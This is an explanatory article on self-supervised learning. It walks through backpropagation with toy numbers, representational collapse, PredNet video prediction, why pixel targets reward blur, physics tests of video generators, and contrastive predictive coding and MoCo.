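# Learning without human labels: can predicting raw sensory data replace supervised error signals?

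## What a label does in training, and what could replace it

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on correct answers that a program computes from the data itself, so nobody has to write them down. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called its weight. Training changes the weights until the network's output comes close to a target. In image recognition, the targets long came from people who looked at photographs and typed in what each one showed. These labels are expensive, and learning from them is a poor model of how an animal learns to see. Prince, Eyono and colleagues (2021) note in *Current State and Future Directions for Learning in Biological Recurrent Neural Networks* that animals rarely get precise feedback from outside, and that a prevalent guess is that their brains learn by predicting instead. They add that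 what the brain is optimising is largely unknown.

The machine version of that guess is to hide some of the data, such as the next frame of a video or a patch of a photograph, and train a network to fill it in. Researchers hope that a network can only get good at this by learning something about objects, depth and motion. Before asking whether it does, it helps to see what the label does in training, and a very small network is enough to show that.

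### One error and two weights

Suppose a network has one input, one output and one hidden unit between them. An input of 1 passes through a connection of weight 0.5, so the hidden unit's value is 0.5. That value passes through a connection of weight 2, so the output is 1. If a person has labelled this input 0, the output is too high by 1, and this difference is the error.

Both weights contributed to the error, and the training program has to work out how much each one contributed. In *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, a survey of learning rules modelled on the nervous system, Ororbia (2023) calls this task credit assignment, which means giving each element of a system credit or blame according to its contribution to the final output. The standard solution is backpropagation. The best-known account of it is *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams,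 1986), which mentions that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had found variants independently.

The method first scores how wrong the network is by taking half the square of the error, which here gives 0.5. For each weight, the program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score rises as the weight increases. It works backwards from the output. As the output rises, the score rises at a rate equal to the error, which is 1. The output weight multiplies a hidden value of 0.5, so a small increase in that weight raises the output by half as much, and the weight's gradient is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. A small increase in the hidden weight raises the hidden value by the same amount, because the input is 1, and raises the output by twice that amount, because the output weight is 2. The hidden weight's gradient is therefore 1 × 2 × 1 = 2.

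The program then moves each weight slightly against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the output weight goes from 2 to 1.95 and the hidden weight from 0.5 to 0.3, so the output drops from 1 to 0.585. More steps bring it closer to 0. In a larger network, a hidden unit feeds many units above it, and the program adds up the error signals that come back through those connections. Rumelhart and colleagues also pass each unit's total input through an S-shaped curve, so every product includes the slope of that curve. Otherwise, the arithmetic is the same for a network with billions of weights.

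The factor of 2 in the hidden weight's gradient is awkward because it is the value of a different connection, the output weight. If the output weight had been 0.1, with the same hidden weight and input, the output would have been 0.05 and the hidden weight's gradient 0.005, which is 400 times smaller. In *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017) point out that in brains, too, the credit due to a connection early in a pathway depends on all the connections that link it to what happens later.

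### Swapping the label for the next reading

If the input is a reading from a light sensor, the sensor's next reading can replace the label as the target. Suppose that next reading is 0.4. The output is still 1, so the error is 0.6, and the same two chains of multiplication give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the output weight and 0.6 × 2 × 1 = 1.2 for the hidden weight.

| | Target is a label | Target is the next reading |
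|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.4 |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Error | 1 | 0.6 |
| Gradient of the output weight | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gradient of the hidden weight | 2 | 1.2 |
| Output after one step of a tenth | 0.585 | 0.749 |

The training procedure is the same for both targets, though the numbers differ. In Ororbia's equations, the target can be a label or the input itself. But the weights come to encode different things. Training towards 0 fits them to a category that a person had in mind, while training towards 0.4 fits them to how brightness at one moment relates to brightness at the next. Nothing guarantees that learning this relationship will help someone who wants the category.

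Anyone who wants to learn without labels, or the way a brain might, has to work out where the target comes from and how the error reaches the hidden layers. Discussions of "brain-like" or "unsupervised" learning often treat these as one problem, but two old complaints about backpropagation as a theory of the brain show that they are separate. In 1992 Becker and Hinton, in *A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, called standard backpropagation implausible as a model of perceptual learning because it needs an external teacher to specify the output. The light sensor answers that complaint by supplying the target. Guerguiev and colleagues object to how the error reaches the hidden layers. To get the hidden weight's gradient, the program had to read the value 2 off a connection elsewhere in the network. In a brain, the early visual areas would need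 precise information about billions of connections downstream, and no known physiological mechanism could deliver it. Changing the target from 0 to 0.4 doesn't address this objection.

The label and the backward pass can also be replaced separately. Guerguiev and colleagues kept the labels but changed how feedback reached the hidden layer. They trained a simulated network to sort handwritten digits, using a teaching signal that pushed the output units towards the correct answer. Feedback reached the hidden layer through random weights instead of copies of the real downstream ones, and the network still did better than one with no hidden layer. Most self-supervised systems change the target and leave backpropagation unchanged. A system that dropped both the label and the full backward pass would be a much bigger departure, and results on self-supervision alone are no evidence that it would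 work.

### Kinds of supervision, and how anyone checks the result

Supervised training, in the strict sense, uses targets that people wrote specifically for training. Antikythera's *Learning* gives the example of a banana detector with two output units. Someone collects many images, some of bananas and some of other things, and labels each with a single bit that specifies which unit should switch on.

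Weakly supervised training uses text or tags that happened to come with the data, such as the captions under photographs on the web. People wrote these captions for purposes other than training a model, and the captions leave out most of what a picture contains. Self-supervised training uses targets that a program computes from the data, such as the next sensor reading, a hidden patch, or a second view of the same scene. Weakly supervised training causes confusion because it relies heavily on human descriptions even though no one labeled the data for training.

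Under any of these regimes, the target specifies only the output. Rumelhart and colleagues stressed that the task does not specify the desired states of the hidden units, so the learning procedure has to determine what they represent. Their family-tree experiment illustrates this. They turned two twelve-person family trees, one English and one Italian with identical structure, into 104 facts, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. The network received the first two items and had to produce the third. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input carried no information about who was related to whom. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, the network also got the other four right. Of the six hidden units that took input from the person's name, one mostly separated English from Italian, another tracked the person's generation, which no target specified,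 and a third tracked the branch of the family.

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into internal numbers like these. The list of numbers is called the input's representation, or embedding. In a supervised banana detector, the encoder is a by-product. In self-supervised vision, engineers train a network to fill in missing patches mainly to get a good encoder, so after training they usually keep the encoder and discard the part that filled in the patches.

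Researchers usually judge an encoder with a probe. They hold the encoder's weights fixed, run labelled images through it and train a small classifier on the resulting representations. If the classifier does well, the representations must already contain the information it needs in an easily accessible form. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the representation's numbers for each category and picks the category with the largest sum. A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to train and gives a new image the label of the labelled images whose representations are closest to its own. An attentive probe is somewhat more powerful and learns which parts of an image or video to weigh most heavily before it classifies.

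All of these use labels. When a paper reports a system's accuracy at naming objects "without labels", it means that the representation was learned without them. Measuring the accuracy still requires a labelled test set and nearly always a labelled training set for the probe. This is a fair way to measure, since the frozen encoder learns nothing from the probe's labels. But a team that tries ten training recipes and publishes the one with the best probe score has used labels to choose the recipe, even if no gradient from a label ever reached the encoder. Probes can also miss information. A failed linear probe shows that a weighted sum can't extract the information, not that the information is absent.

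### Two early experiments

Researchers were already using data as its own training target by the late 1980s. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) showed that a network designed by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman to predict the next element of a sequence could learn to recognise strings from a small artificial grammar perfectly. Elman (1990) gives a fuller account in *Finding Structure in Time*. His network took in one item at a time and had to predict the next. It also received a copy of its own hidden units' values from the previous step, which served as its memory. The error came from comparing the prediction with the item that actually arrived, and backpropagation adjusted the weights, as it did in training with human labels.

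In one experiment, Elman trained a network on 200 artificial sentences, built from a vocabulary of 15 words and run together into 4,963 letters with no spaces. After ten passes through the data, the network was still a mediocre predictor overall, but its error was high at the first letter of each word and fell as the word went on, so a plot of the error roughly showed where the words were. Elman presented this only as evidence that the signal contains a cue to word boundaries, not as a model of how children learn words. The boundaries were also imprecise, since common strings of letters can look like words.

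A second experiment used 10,000 sentences of two or three words, drawn from a vocabulary of 29. Each word was coded as a string of 31 digits with a single 1 in a different place, so the codes contained no information about which words were similar. The network learned how likely each word was to come next. Its error was 0.053 when Elman compared its outputs with the true probabilities. Measured against the word that actually came next, the error was 0.88, where switching every output off would have scored 1.0, but no network could have predicted that word with certainty. Elman then averaged the hidden values for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs and, within the nouns, living things from objects and people from animals.

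Learning may not account for all of this. Elman reports that a colleague, Tony Plate, warned him that averages of this kind could group words by category even in an untrained network, because words of the same category follow similar words. Elman responded by also grouping all the individual occurrences, and none landed under the wrong word. This addresses part of the concern, but Elman doesn't report running the same sentences through an untrained network, which would have addressed the rest.

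Becker and Hinton took the training target from inside the network. Their data were random-dot stereograms, pairs of dot patterns that each look like noise alone and reveal the shape of a surface only through small shifts between them. One module, a group of units, received a patch from both patterns, and a second module received the adjacent patch. Training pushed the two modules' outputs to agree, so each output served as a teaching signal for the other module. Depth was the only property of the dots that varied smoothly across a surface, so it was the only thing the outputs could agree on, and the modules learned to compute it. An extended version learned to estimate the depth of a patch from its neighbours. On one family of curved surfaces, the ideal weights for the four nearest patches are −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167, and the network learned −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131.

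### Collapse

The simplest way to make two modules agree is to penalise the squared difference between their outputs. Becker and Hinton report in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities* that both modules then usually settle on the same constant output, whatever they receive, so they agree perfectly but their outputs carry no information about the input.

The two-weight network fails the same way. Suppose the reading is still 1 and the next reading 0.4, but the target is now the hidden unit's response to the next reading. With a hidden weight of 0.5, the target is 0.2. The prediction is still 1, so the error is 0.8. Lowering the output weight to 0.4, the true ratio of the second reading to the first, removes the error. Setting the hidden weight to 0 also removes it, but without capturing that relation. The hidden value is then 0 for any reading, so the prediction,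 target and error are 0 for every pair of readings.

Training finds the easy repair here, though it doesn't have to. If the program counts the hidden weight's effect on both the prediction and the target, the gradients are 1.28 for the hidden weight and 0.4 for the output weight, so the hidden weight shrinks much faster. If training continues in small steps until it converges, the hidden weight reaches 0 and the output weight stops at about 1.92, far from the correct value of 0.4.

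In this failure, called collapse, the encoder gives every input the same representation, which makes prediction perfect but useless. Because the training error looks excellent, detecting collapse takes a probe or a check of how much the representations vary. Collapse of this kind cannot happen while the target is raw data, since the sensor's next reading stays 0.4 whatever the weights are. It becomes a danger when the network helps produce its own target, as in latent prediction, where the network predicts representations instead of pixels.

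Becker and Hinton ruled out constant outputs by rewarding agreement relative to variation. They compared how much the sum of the two outputs varies across the data with how much their difference varies, so two constant outputs no longer get the best score. *Learning spatially coherent properties of the visual world in connectionist networks* (1991) applies the same kind of method to surfaces and describes the general aim as scoring the quality of a representation without specifying any unit's output. Much of the later work on latent prediction has been on better ways to rule out constant outputs.

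### Why text does not settle it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, spend the first stage of their training learning to predict the next token of existing text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. This is Elman's task on an enormous scale, with a different kind of network. The target comes from the data, and the error travels by backpropagation. If this produces systems that can write and reason, it might seem that the caution above is unnecessary and that the same method will work on video given enough time and computing power.

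But text is an unusual kind of data because people wrote it. Someone who writes about a cat has noticed it, thought it worth mentioning and left out the pattern of the carpet it was sitting on. The word "cat" therefore carries the same sort of human judgement as a label, even though nobody wrote it as one. A camera, by contrast, records the carpet in as much detail as the cat. Elman's sentences are the extreme case. A program produced them by filling in 15 templates with words from prepared classes, such as human nouns, breakable objects and verbs of perception, so the classes that turned up in the hidden units were already in the sentences.

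People also chose the units of text, which arrives already cut into letters and words from a fixed list. This matters when the future is uncertain, because a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible outcomes. In Elman's coding, with one output for each word, the average of "cat" and "dog" is a half on each word's output. Those are the correct odds if the two words are equally likely, and this is why the network could end up so close to the true frequencies. For a video frame, the outputs are brightness values. If a ball may roll left or right, the average of the two frames shows a faint ball in both places, which never happens. There is no list of all possible next frames over which to spread the odds. So a method that handles uncertainty well in text can handle it badly in pixels, even though the rule for computing the error is the same.

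Sensory data may have one advantage over text, however. Elman pointed out that nothing tied his network's word classes to the world, and repeated Jay McClelland's joke that the task was like learning a language from the radio. Cameras and microphones record the world directly, and if a network can learn the world's structure by predicting those recordings, it might also learn things no one bothers to write down, such as how far away a cup is or what happens when it tips.

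Elman's experiment with letters without spaces is also a little encouraging, since words began to emerge from predicting letters. But letters are themselves the result of several steps of human simplification of the sound of speech. In video, the smallest units are brightness values at points on a sensor, which involve no human judgement, and the most direct experiment is to have a network predict them.

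## PredNet: predicting the next video frame pixel by pixel

In *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) trained a network called PredNet to predict each brightness value in the next frame of a video. They argued that a network can only do this well if it has at least an implicit model of the objects in a scene and how they can move. The design follows predictive coding, a theory of the cortex in which higher brain areas constantly send down predictions of the input to lower areas, and the lower areas send up only the errors in those predictions.

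### Two passes for every frame

PredNet is a stack of four or five layers. Each layer has four groups of units, one each for its target, its prediction of that target, the error, and a representation with a memory of earlier frames. In the bottom layer, the target is the video frame.

For each frame, the program goes through the stack twice, first from top to bottom. The top layer updates its representation using its previous representation and previous error. Each lower layer does the same, but also uses the new representation from the layer above.

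The second pass runs upwards. The bottom layer turns its representation into a predicted frame and compares it with the real one. Suppose a pixel's real brightness is 0.7 and its predicted brightness is 0.5. One error unit records the shortfall, 0.2, and a partner unit, which records overshoot, stays at 0. If the real brightness were 0.4, the first unit would hold 0 and its partner 0.1. The bottom layer sends these errors up instead of the frame. The second layer runs them through learned filters, keeps the largest value in each small block and uses the result as its own target. It then subtracts its own prediction and sends up the errors, and so on to the top layer.

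The second layer therefore predicts a filtered version of the first layer's mistakes. On the first frame of a sequence, the memory is empty, so the predicted frame is uniform. On the second frame, the network has no information about motion yet, so it predicts a blurry copy of the first. After that, its predictions begin to follow the movement.

### The loss, and how the error reaches the weights

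Training minimises a weighted total of the error units' activity:

loss = Σₜ λₜ Σₗ (λₗ / nₗ) Σ Eₗ

The innermost sum runs over the nₗ error units of layer l at frame t. The weight λₗ sets how much layer l counts, and λₜ is 0 for the first frame and 1 for the others. Each error unit holds the size of a prediction error, so the loss sums absolute rather than squared errors.

Lotter and colleagues compared two main ways of weighting the layers' errors. L0 counts only the bottom layer's error, while L_all gives the bottom layer a weight of 1 and every higher layer a weight of 0.1. Giving all layers equal weight made the predictions considerably worse. A mild form of collapse may partly explain this, since the higher layers' targets come from the network's own filters, and filters that output zero would eliminate the higher layers' errors.

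L0 does not train the upper layers to predict their targets accurately. They still subtract one quantity from another, but training adjusts both only to improve the pixel predictions at the bottom layer.

PredNet therefore contains two kinds of error signal. One is the activity of the error units, which travels up the stack while the network runs. The other is the gradient that changes the weights, which the program computes by backpropagation, as in supervised training, but with the next frame in place of a human label. Because each frame's representation depends on the previous one, the program treats a ten-frame sequence as one very deep network and carries the derivatives back through both the layers and time. Calculating how much a top-layer weight contributed to a wrong pixel requires using all the connections in between, a requirement that Guerguiev and colleagues thought no brain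 could meet.

### Rotating faces and car cameras

The first experiment used 16,000 short sequences of computer-generated faces turning at constant speed. The second used about 41,000 frames from a camera on the roof of a car in Germany for training, and dashboard video from Los Angeles for testing. Lotter and colleagues compared PredNet with two baselines. One was a control network of the same general design whose layers sent up their ordinary activity instead of their errors, and the other repeated the last frame. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel.

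| | Rotating faces | Car video |
|---|---|---|
| PredNet, bottom layer's loss only (L0) | 0.0152 | 0.00313 |
| PredNet, all layers' losses (L_all) | 0.0157 | 0.00333 |
| Control that sends up activity | 0.0180 | 0.00367 |
| Repeating the last frame | 0.125 | 0.00795 |

On the car video, the control achieves most of PredNet's gain over repeating the last frame. Sending prediction errors up to higher layers, the feature that comes from predictive coding, cuts the remaining error by about 15%. This helps much less than training on next-frame prediction does.

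What the representations contain is more important. For the faces, a linear probe could generally recover the angle, the speed of turning and part of the face's identity better from a trained PredNet than from an untrained one with random weights. Elman's word experiment lacked this comparison with an untrained network. Lotter and colleagues then took 25 new faces, each in 56 orientations, trained a linear classifier on some of the orientations and tested it on the rest. PredNet did better than two networks trained to reconstruct single images.

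For driving, they trained PredNet on about seven hours of mostly motorway video and fitted a linear layer to estimate the steering angle. With 1,000 labelled frames, it explained 74% of the variance in the angle. With 25,000, its mean squared error was 2.14 square degrees, against about 4 for a supervised network trained on 396,000 labelled frames. However, PredNet used ten frames for each estimate while the supervised network used only one, and the test segments came from the same eleven videos as the training data. Steering also suits next-frame prediction, because turning the wheel shifts the whole picture sideways and the predictor has to track that shift.

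The loss setting that predicted pixels better did not always give the more useful representation. L_all was worse than L0 at predicting pixels in both experiments, but it was better at recognising faces. On steering, it was worse than L0 and slightly worse than the control.

### Later tests of PredNet

Motion in car video is smooth and almost constant. Rane, Szügyi and colleagues (2019), in *PredNet and Predictive Coding*, trained ten versions on harder video: 220,000 crowd-sourced clips with 174 fine-grained action labels, which distinguish, for example, putting something on a table from pretending to. When nothing had moved in the previous two frames, PredNet copied the last frame. When something moved smoothly, it continued the movement. When the motion could go several ways, as with a thumb that might move up, move down or stay still, it blurred the region. When they fed PredNet its own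 predictions as input, it went back to copying the last frame after two steps. The results also depended heavily on the frame rate, since hardly anything changes between frames at a high rate, and the jumps are too abrupt to predict at a low one.

Rane and colleagues also compared PredNet with predictive coding theory, in which each layer accounts for part of the signal, so the error should shrink from lower layers to higher ones. In PredNet the average error grew instead. L0 also beat L_all again, although a faithful implementation of the theory should benefit from reducing the error at every layer. They concluded that PredNet works as two parts, a bottom layer that generates the frame and a single deep network above it that supplies context.

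Finally, they attached an action classifier to the top layer and trained it together with frame prediction. The classifier chose the right label 28.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the dataset's original baseline and 51.38% for the best system then available. Labels helped train this network, so the score is weak evidence of what it learned from prediction alone, and a frozen PredNet would probably have scored lower.

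Other researchers treated PredNet as a model of human vision. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported that a PredNet trained on head-camera video predicted rotation in Rotating Snakes, a still picture that appears to turn. *Motion Illusions Generated Using Predictive Neural Networks Also Fool Humans* (2021) cites this as strong evidence that predictive coding is a major cause of such illusions in people. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the original result and then trained ten more PredNets on the same video from different random starting weights. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. None predicted rotation in a greyscale version, which works on people, and neither did ten more networks trained on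 greyscale video. People also differ in how they see these illusions, but if only four networks out of ten show the effect, learning to predict doesn't reliably produce it.

### Why pixel targets reward blur

The blurred thumb is an instance of the averaging problem, which doesn't depend on PredNet's design. Suppose the ball that may roll left or right is about to enter one of two dark pixels. Half the time it goes left, making the pixels (1, 0), and half the time it goes right, making them (0, 1), with no clue in the earlier frames. A network that predicts (0.5, 0.5) misses each pixel by 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it predicts (1, 0) instead, its error is 0 when the ball goes left and 1 + 1 = 2 when it goes right, which averages 1. Training on squared error therefore favours the blurred prediction.

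Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) described this problem in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, before PredNet existed, and noted that it gets worse the further ahead a network predicts. They expected absolute error, which PredNet uses, to reduce the problem without removing it. With absolute error, the blurred guess and the committed guess in the example both have an average error of 1, so training favours neither. If the ball could go to any of three pixels, committing to one pixel gives an average error of 4/3, and so does putting a third of a ball in each. The best prediction is no ball at all, which gives an error of exactly 1 because each pixel is dark two times out of three.

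Mathieu and colleagues added a second network that learned to tell real continuations from generated ones, and trained the predictor both to match the data and to fool this network. The second network can easily reject a half-ball in two places, so the predictor does better by picking one real possibility. In the moving parts of test videos, their best combination of losses came much closer to the true next frame than plain squared error did, scoring 31.5 against 27.6 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. Repeating the last frame scored 28.6, and a conventional method that extrapolates the motion scored 31.6. The scale is itself computed from squared error, so no rival could have beaten the squared-error network by so much if averaging had been its only fault.

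### Hiding patches instead of the future

One reply to the objection is that a blurred prediction matters less if nobody intends to use the picture. The masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts a photograph into patches and hides a random selection. According to the summary in *DIME* (2026), its encoder processes only the visible patches, and the training target is the missing content. The prediction is still blurred where the visible patches don't determine the hidden content, but engineers keep only the encoder, which may have learned a good deal about objects during training.

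The masked version can also make the task less ambiguous. *DIME* describes a variant called SiamMAE that predicts the hidden patches of a future frame from a complete earlier frame. In the ball example, if one of the two future pixels is visible, the other can be inferred from it.

*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) introduces Pixio, a version of MAE with three small changes, trained on 2 billion web images. Pixio performed comparably to or better than DINOv3, a leading self-supervised image system, which suggests that pixel targets remain competitive at large scale. This weakens the claim that pixel prediction must waste a network's effort on detail. However, the result is for still images, and uncertainty about what a hidden patch contains is different from uncertainty about what happens next in a video. Another approach is to predict latent representations,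 which can leave out unpredictable detail.

### Sampling one future

Generative video models still work with pixels, or a compressed version of them, but avoid the average by drawing one future at random. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from real videos. Squared error does no harm here, because a noisy version of the true future still contains information about which future occurred. Suppose the ball went left, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changed (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.2). Given those values, left is about 16 times as likely as right, so the best squared-error guess is roughly (0.94, 0.06), which is nearly sharp. To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise, where the best guess is still the blurry average, and removes a little noise at a time. Early on, chance makes the picture lean toward one future, and each later step makes that future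 sharper.

This solves the blur, but a sharp video can still show an impossible future. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, using recordings of real experiments in mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism. A generator receives the start of a recording and a text description, then continues the video for five seconds. A program compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated video and in the real continuation. Across six models, including Sora and Runway, they found physical understanding "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism".

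*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited this test and found that 69 of its 198 prompts were unclear and that 59 recordings contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One generator, asked for a stationary rubber duck on a table, added a hand that touched it. With clearer prompts and cleaned recordings, six newer generators scored between 25 and 35 out of 100, and their ranking changed. The highest score on the original test is 62.6. Even after these fixes, a valid future can still lose points for differing from the recorded one. In the ball example, a perfect generator would match the recording only half the time.

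Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided this by testing relations that must hold in every valid future. Two blocks of different mass that start together on identical slopes should reach the bottom together, whatever the camera angle or frame rate. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the difference between the two measurements to their sum, so blocks that arrive after 20 and 30 frames score 0.8. Six generators all scored around 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality, but none averaged above 0.42 on the *Principia* tests across eight kinds of motion. Google's Omni reached 0.85 on sliding blocks, but no model exceeded 0.08 on collisions that test momentum. Increasing the Cosmos model from 2 to 14 billion parameters raised its score on friction from 0.08 to 0.32 but lowered its score on bouncing balls from 0.27 to 0.18.

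The broadest of these tests, *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers 40 tasks, eight generators and 1,280 videos. It measures quantities such as angles, periods and water levels and compares them with physical laws. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100 and the weakest 18.81. All eight scored above 93 on water settling to the same level in connected vessels. On free fall the average was 26.6, and at least 12 of those points were for visual consistency, which implies a physics score of at most about 17 out of 100. Gao and colleagues suggest that the vessels are easier partly because the answer is a stable arrangement, while a falling object has to be in the right place at every moment. Their measuring program gave simulated videos with correct physics an average of 97.5, so measurement errors probably don't explain most of the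 low scores, though generated footage is messier than simple animation.

These generators are also an imperfect test of learning by watching because they take text prompts, so human descriptions helped shape them. The scores also measure only what a generator draws, and it may represent more than that. Thozhiyoor and colleagues cite probing studies in which such models encode some information about three-dimensional structure and motion, even though their videos often break the rules that govern motion.

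## Contrastive predictive coding: picking the true future out of decoys

Unlike text, sound and video have no fixed list of possible futures to which a network can assign probabilities. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), van den Oord, Li and Vinyals therefore built a short list for each prediction, containing the true future and several decoys taken from elsewhere in the data. They trained the network to pick out the true future, so it did not have to generate the future itself.

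*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* also argues that generating the full image is wasteful. An image can contain thousands of bits of information, while a label chosen from 1,024 categories contains 10 bits. A network that has to reconstruct the image spends most of its capacity on detail and often neglects the link between past and future.

### Encode, summarise and score

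In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), an encoder turns a stream of data into a sequence of representations, such as one for every 10 milliseconds of speech. A second network processes these in order and keeps a running summary, called the context.

To predict a certain number of steps ahead, the program multiplies the context by a matrix of learned weights, with a separate matrix for each distance. This gives a list of numbers as long as a representation, and that list is the prediction. The program then multiplies the prediction by a candidate's representation, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the candidate's score:

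sⱼ = zⱼᵀ Wₖ cₜ

Here cₜ is the context at time t, Wₖ is the matrix for k steps ahead and zⱼ is the representation of candidate j. The program turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The loss is minus the logarithm of the true candidate's probability:

loss = −log [ exp(s₊) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

Here s₊ is the score of the true future, and the sum runs over all N candidates, including the true one. Van den Oord and colleagues named this loss InfoNCE, after noise-contrastive estimation, an older statistical method that fits a model by comparing real data with random samples.

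Suppose the true future scores 2 and three decoys score 0. Since e² is 7.389 and e⁰ is 1, the four exponentials sum to 10.389, and the true future's probability is 7.389 / 10.389 = 0.711. The loss is −log 0.711 = 0.341. The error signal on each score is the candidate's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the true future and 0 for a decoy.

| Candidate | Score | Probability | Error signal on the score |
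|---|---|---|---|
| True future | 2 | 0.711 | −0.289 |
| Each of three decoys | 0 | 0.096 | +0.096 |

Training moves each score against its error signal, so the true future's score rises and the decoys' scores fall. A supervised four-class classifier that gave a photograph the scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, when the correct label was the first class, would compute the same loss and the same four errors. The only difference is that nobody has to write the label here, because the program records which candidate it took from the real future.

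Backpropagation then carries the errors down as usual. The three decoy errors add up to 0.289, so each step moves the prediction towards the true representation and away from the average decoy. The errors also reach the encoder through the candidates, since the same encoder produced them. CPC therefore needs no labels but still uses a full backward pass, though a later variant trains each block of the network on its own InfoNCE loss.

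### What the scores come to mean

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the optimal scores. The probability that a given candidate in the list is the true future is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), which is how common the candidate is after this context divided by how common it is in general. The optimal exp(s) is proportional to the same ratio, however many decoys there are.

This handles the ball that may roll left or right. Suppose the data contain ten equally common frames, and only two can follow this context, each half the time. Those two each have a ratio of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the other eight have a ratio of 0. A frame with half a ball on each side never appears among the candidates, so the loss never rewards it. The prediction may still be an average of the two futures' representations, but this does no harm as long as both futures score above the decoys.

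The loss also gives a lower bound on how much information the context and the future share. The bound is log N minus the average loss, where N is the number of candidates. With four candidates and an average loss of 0.341, it is 1.386 − 0.341 = 1.045 nats, or about 1.5 bits. The bound can never exceed log N, so with few candidates it can only show that the context and the future share a little information. It is less clear whether this shared information explains why the method works. Later researchers pointed out that the particular form of the loss might matter more than the information it measures.

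### How decoys prevent collapse

A collapsed encoder, which produces the same output for every input, gives all the candidates the same score. With four candidates, each gets a probability of 1/4 and the InfoNCE loss is log 4 = 1.386, the same as random guessing. With 4,096 candidates, the loss rises to 8.3. Constant outputs would have zero loss under a plain squared difference, but InfoNCE penalizes them because the true future has to score higher than the decoys.

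Decoys rule out complete collapse, but the encoder still has no reason to represent anything beyond what separates the true candidate from the decoys, so the choice of decoys affects what it learns. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this on speech. When the decoys came from various speakers but never from the current recording, a linear probe identified speech sounds with 57.3% accuracy. Adding decoys from the current recording raised accuracy to 64.6%, and using decoys from other recordings by the same speaker also gave 64.6%. Accuracy was probably lower in the first case because the voice alone was often enough to identify the true candidate.

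### Speech and photographs in 2018

The speech experiment used 100 hours of audiobooks read by 251 people. CPC predicted 12 steps ahead, or 120 milliseconds, and a linear probe was then trained to classify either the speech sound or the speaker.

| Representation | Speech sound, 41 classes | Speaker, 251 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Standard hand-designed audio features | 39.7% | 17.6% |
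| CPC | 64.6% | 97.4% |
| Same network trained with labels | 74.6% | 98.5% |

A probe with one hidden layer raised accuracy on speech sounds to 72.5%, so the linear probe had missed some of what CPC had learned.

CPC's results depended heavily on how far ahead it predicted. When it predicted only two steps ahead, the probe reached 28.5%, barely better than an untrained network. Four steps gave 57.6%, twelve gave 64.6%, and sixteen gave slightly less. Sound changes so little in 20 milliseconds that the network can find the true future by its similarity to the present. To predict further ahead, the network has to represent something that lasts longer, such as which sound the speaker is making. PredNet, which predicted only the next frame, had the same problem at high frame rates.

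Photographs have no time order, so van den Oord and colleagues had CPC predict down the image instead. They cut each image into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches, summarised the grid from the top down and predicted the patches up to five rows below. They trained on ImageNet, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without using the labels. A linear probe then classified 48.7% of images correctly, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier label-free method on a comparable network. CPC also improved game-playing agents on four of five tasks and roughly matched an existing method on text.

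*Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues, 2019) improved the method for learning from few labels. Classifiers that started from its representations needed two to five times fewer labels than classifiers trained directly on pixels. Researchers still use the original idea of picking out the true future. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) applies it to agents that learn a model of their environment, and adds the agent's planned actions to the context because the future depends on them.

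### From the next patch to a second crop

For photographs, researchers soon dropped the artificial future. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) took two random crops of the same image, altered their colours and sometimes flipped them. One crop served as the prediction, the other as the true candidate, and crops of other images as the decoys. In the published code for their method, MoCo, the "labels" are all zeros because the program always puts the true candidate in position zero.

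MoCo's main contribution was a larger supply of decoys. If all the decoys come from the current batch of images, the machine's memory limits their number. MoCo instead kept a queue of 65,536 representations from recent batches. It computed them with a second encoder, an early form of teacher network, whose weights were a slowly updated average of the main encoder's, so that old and new entries stayed comparable.

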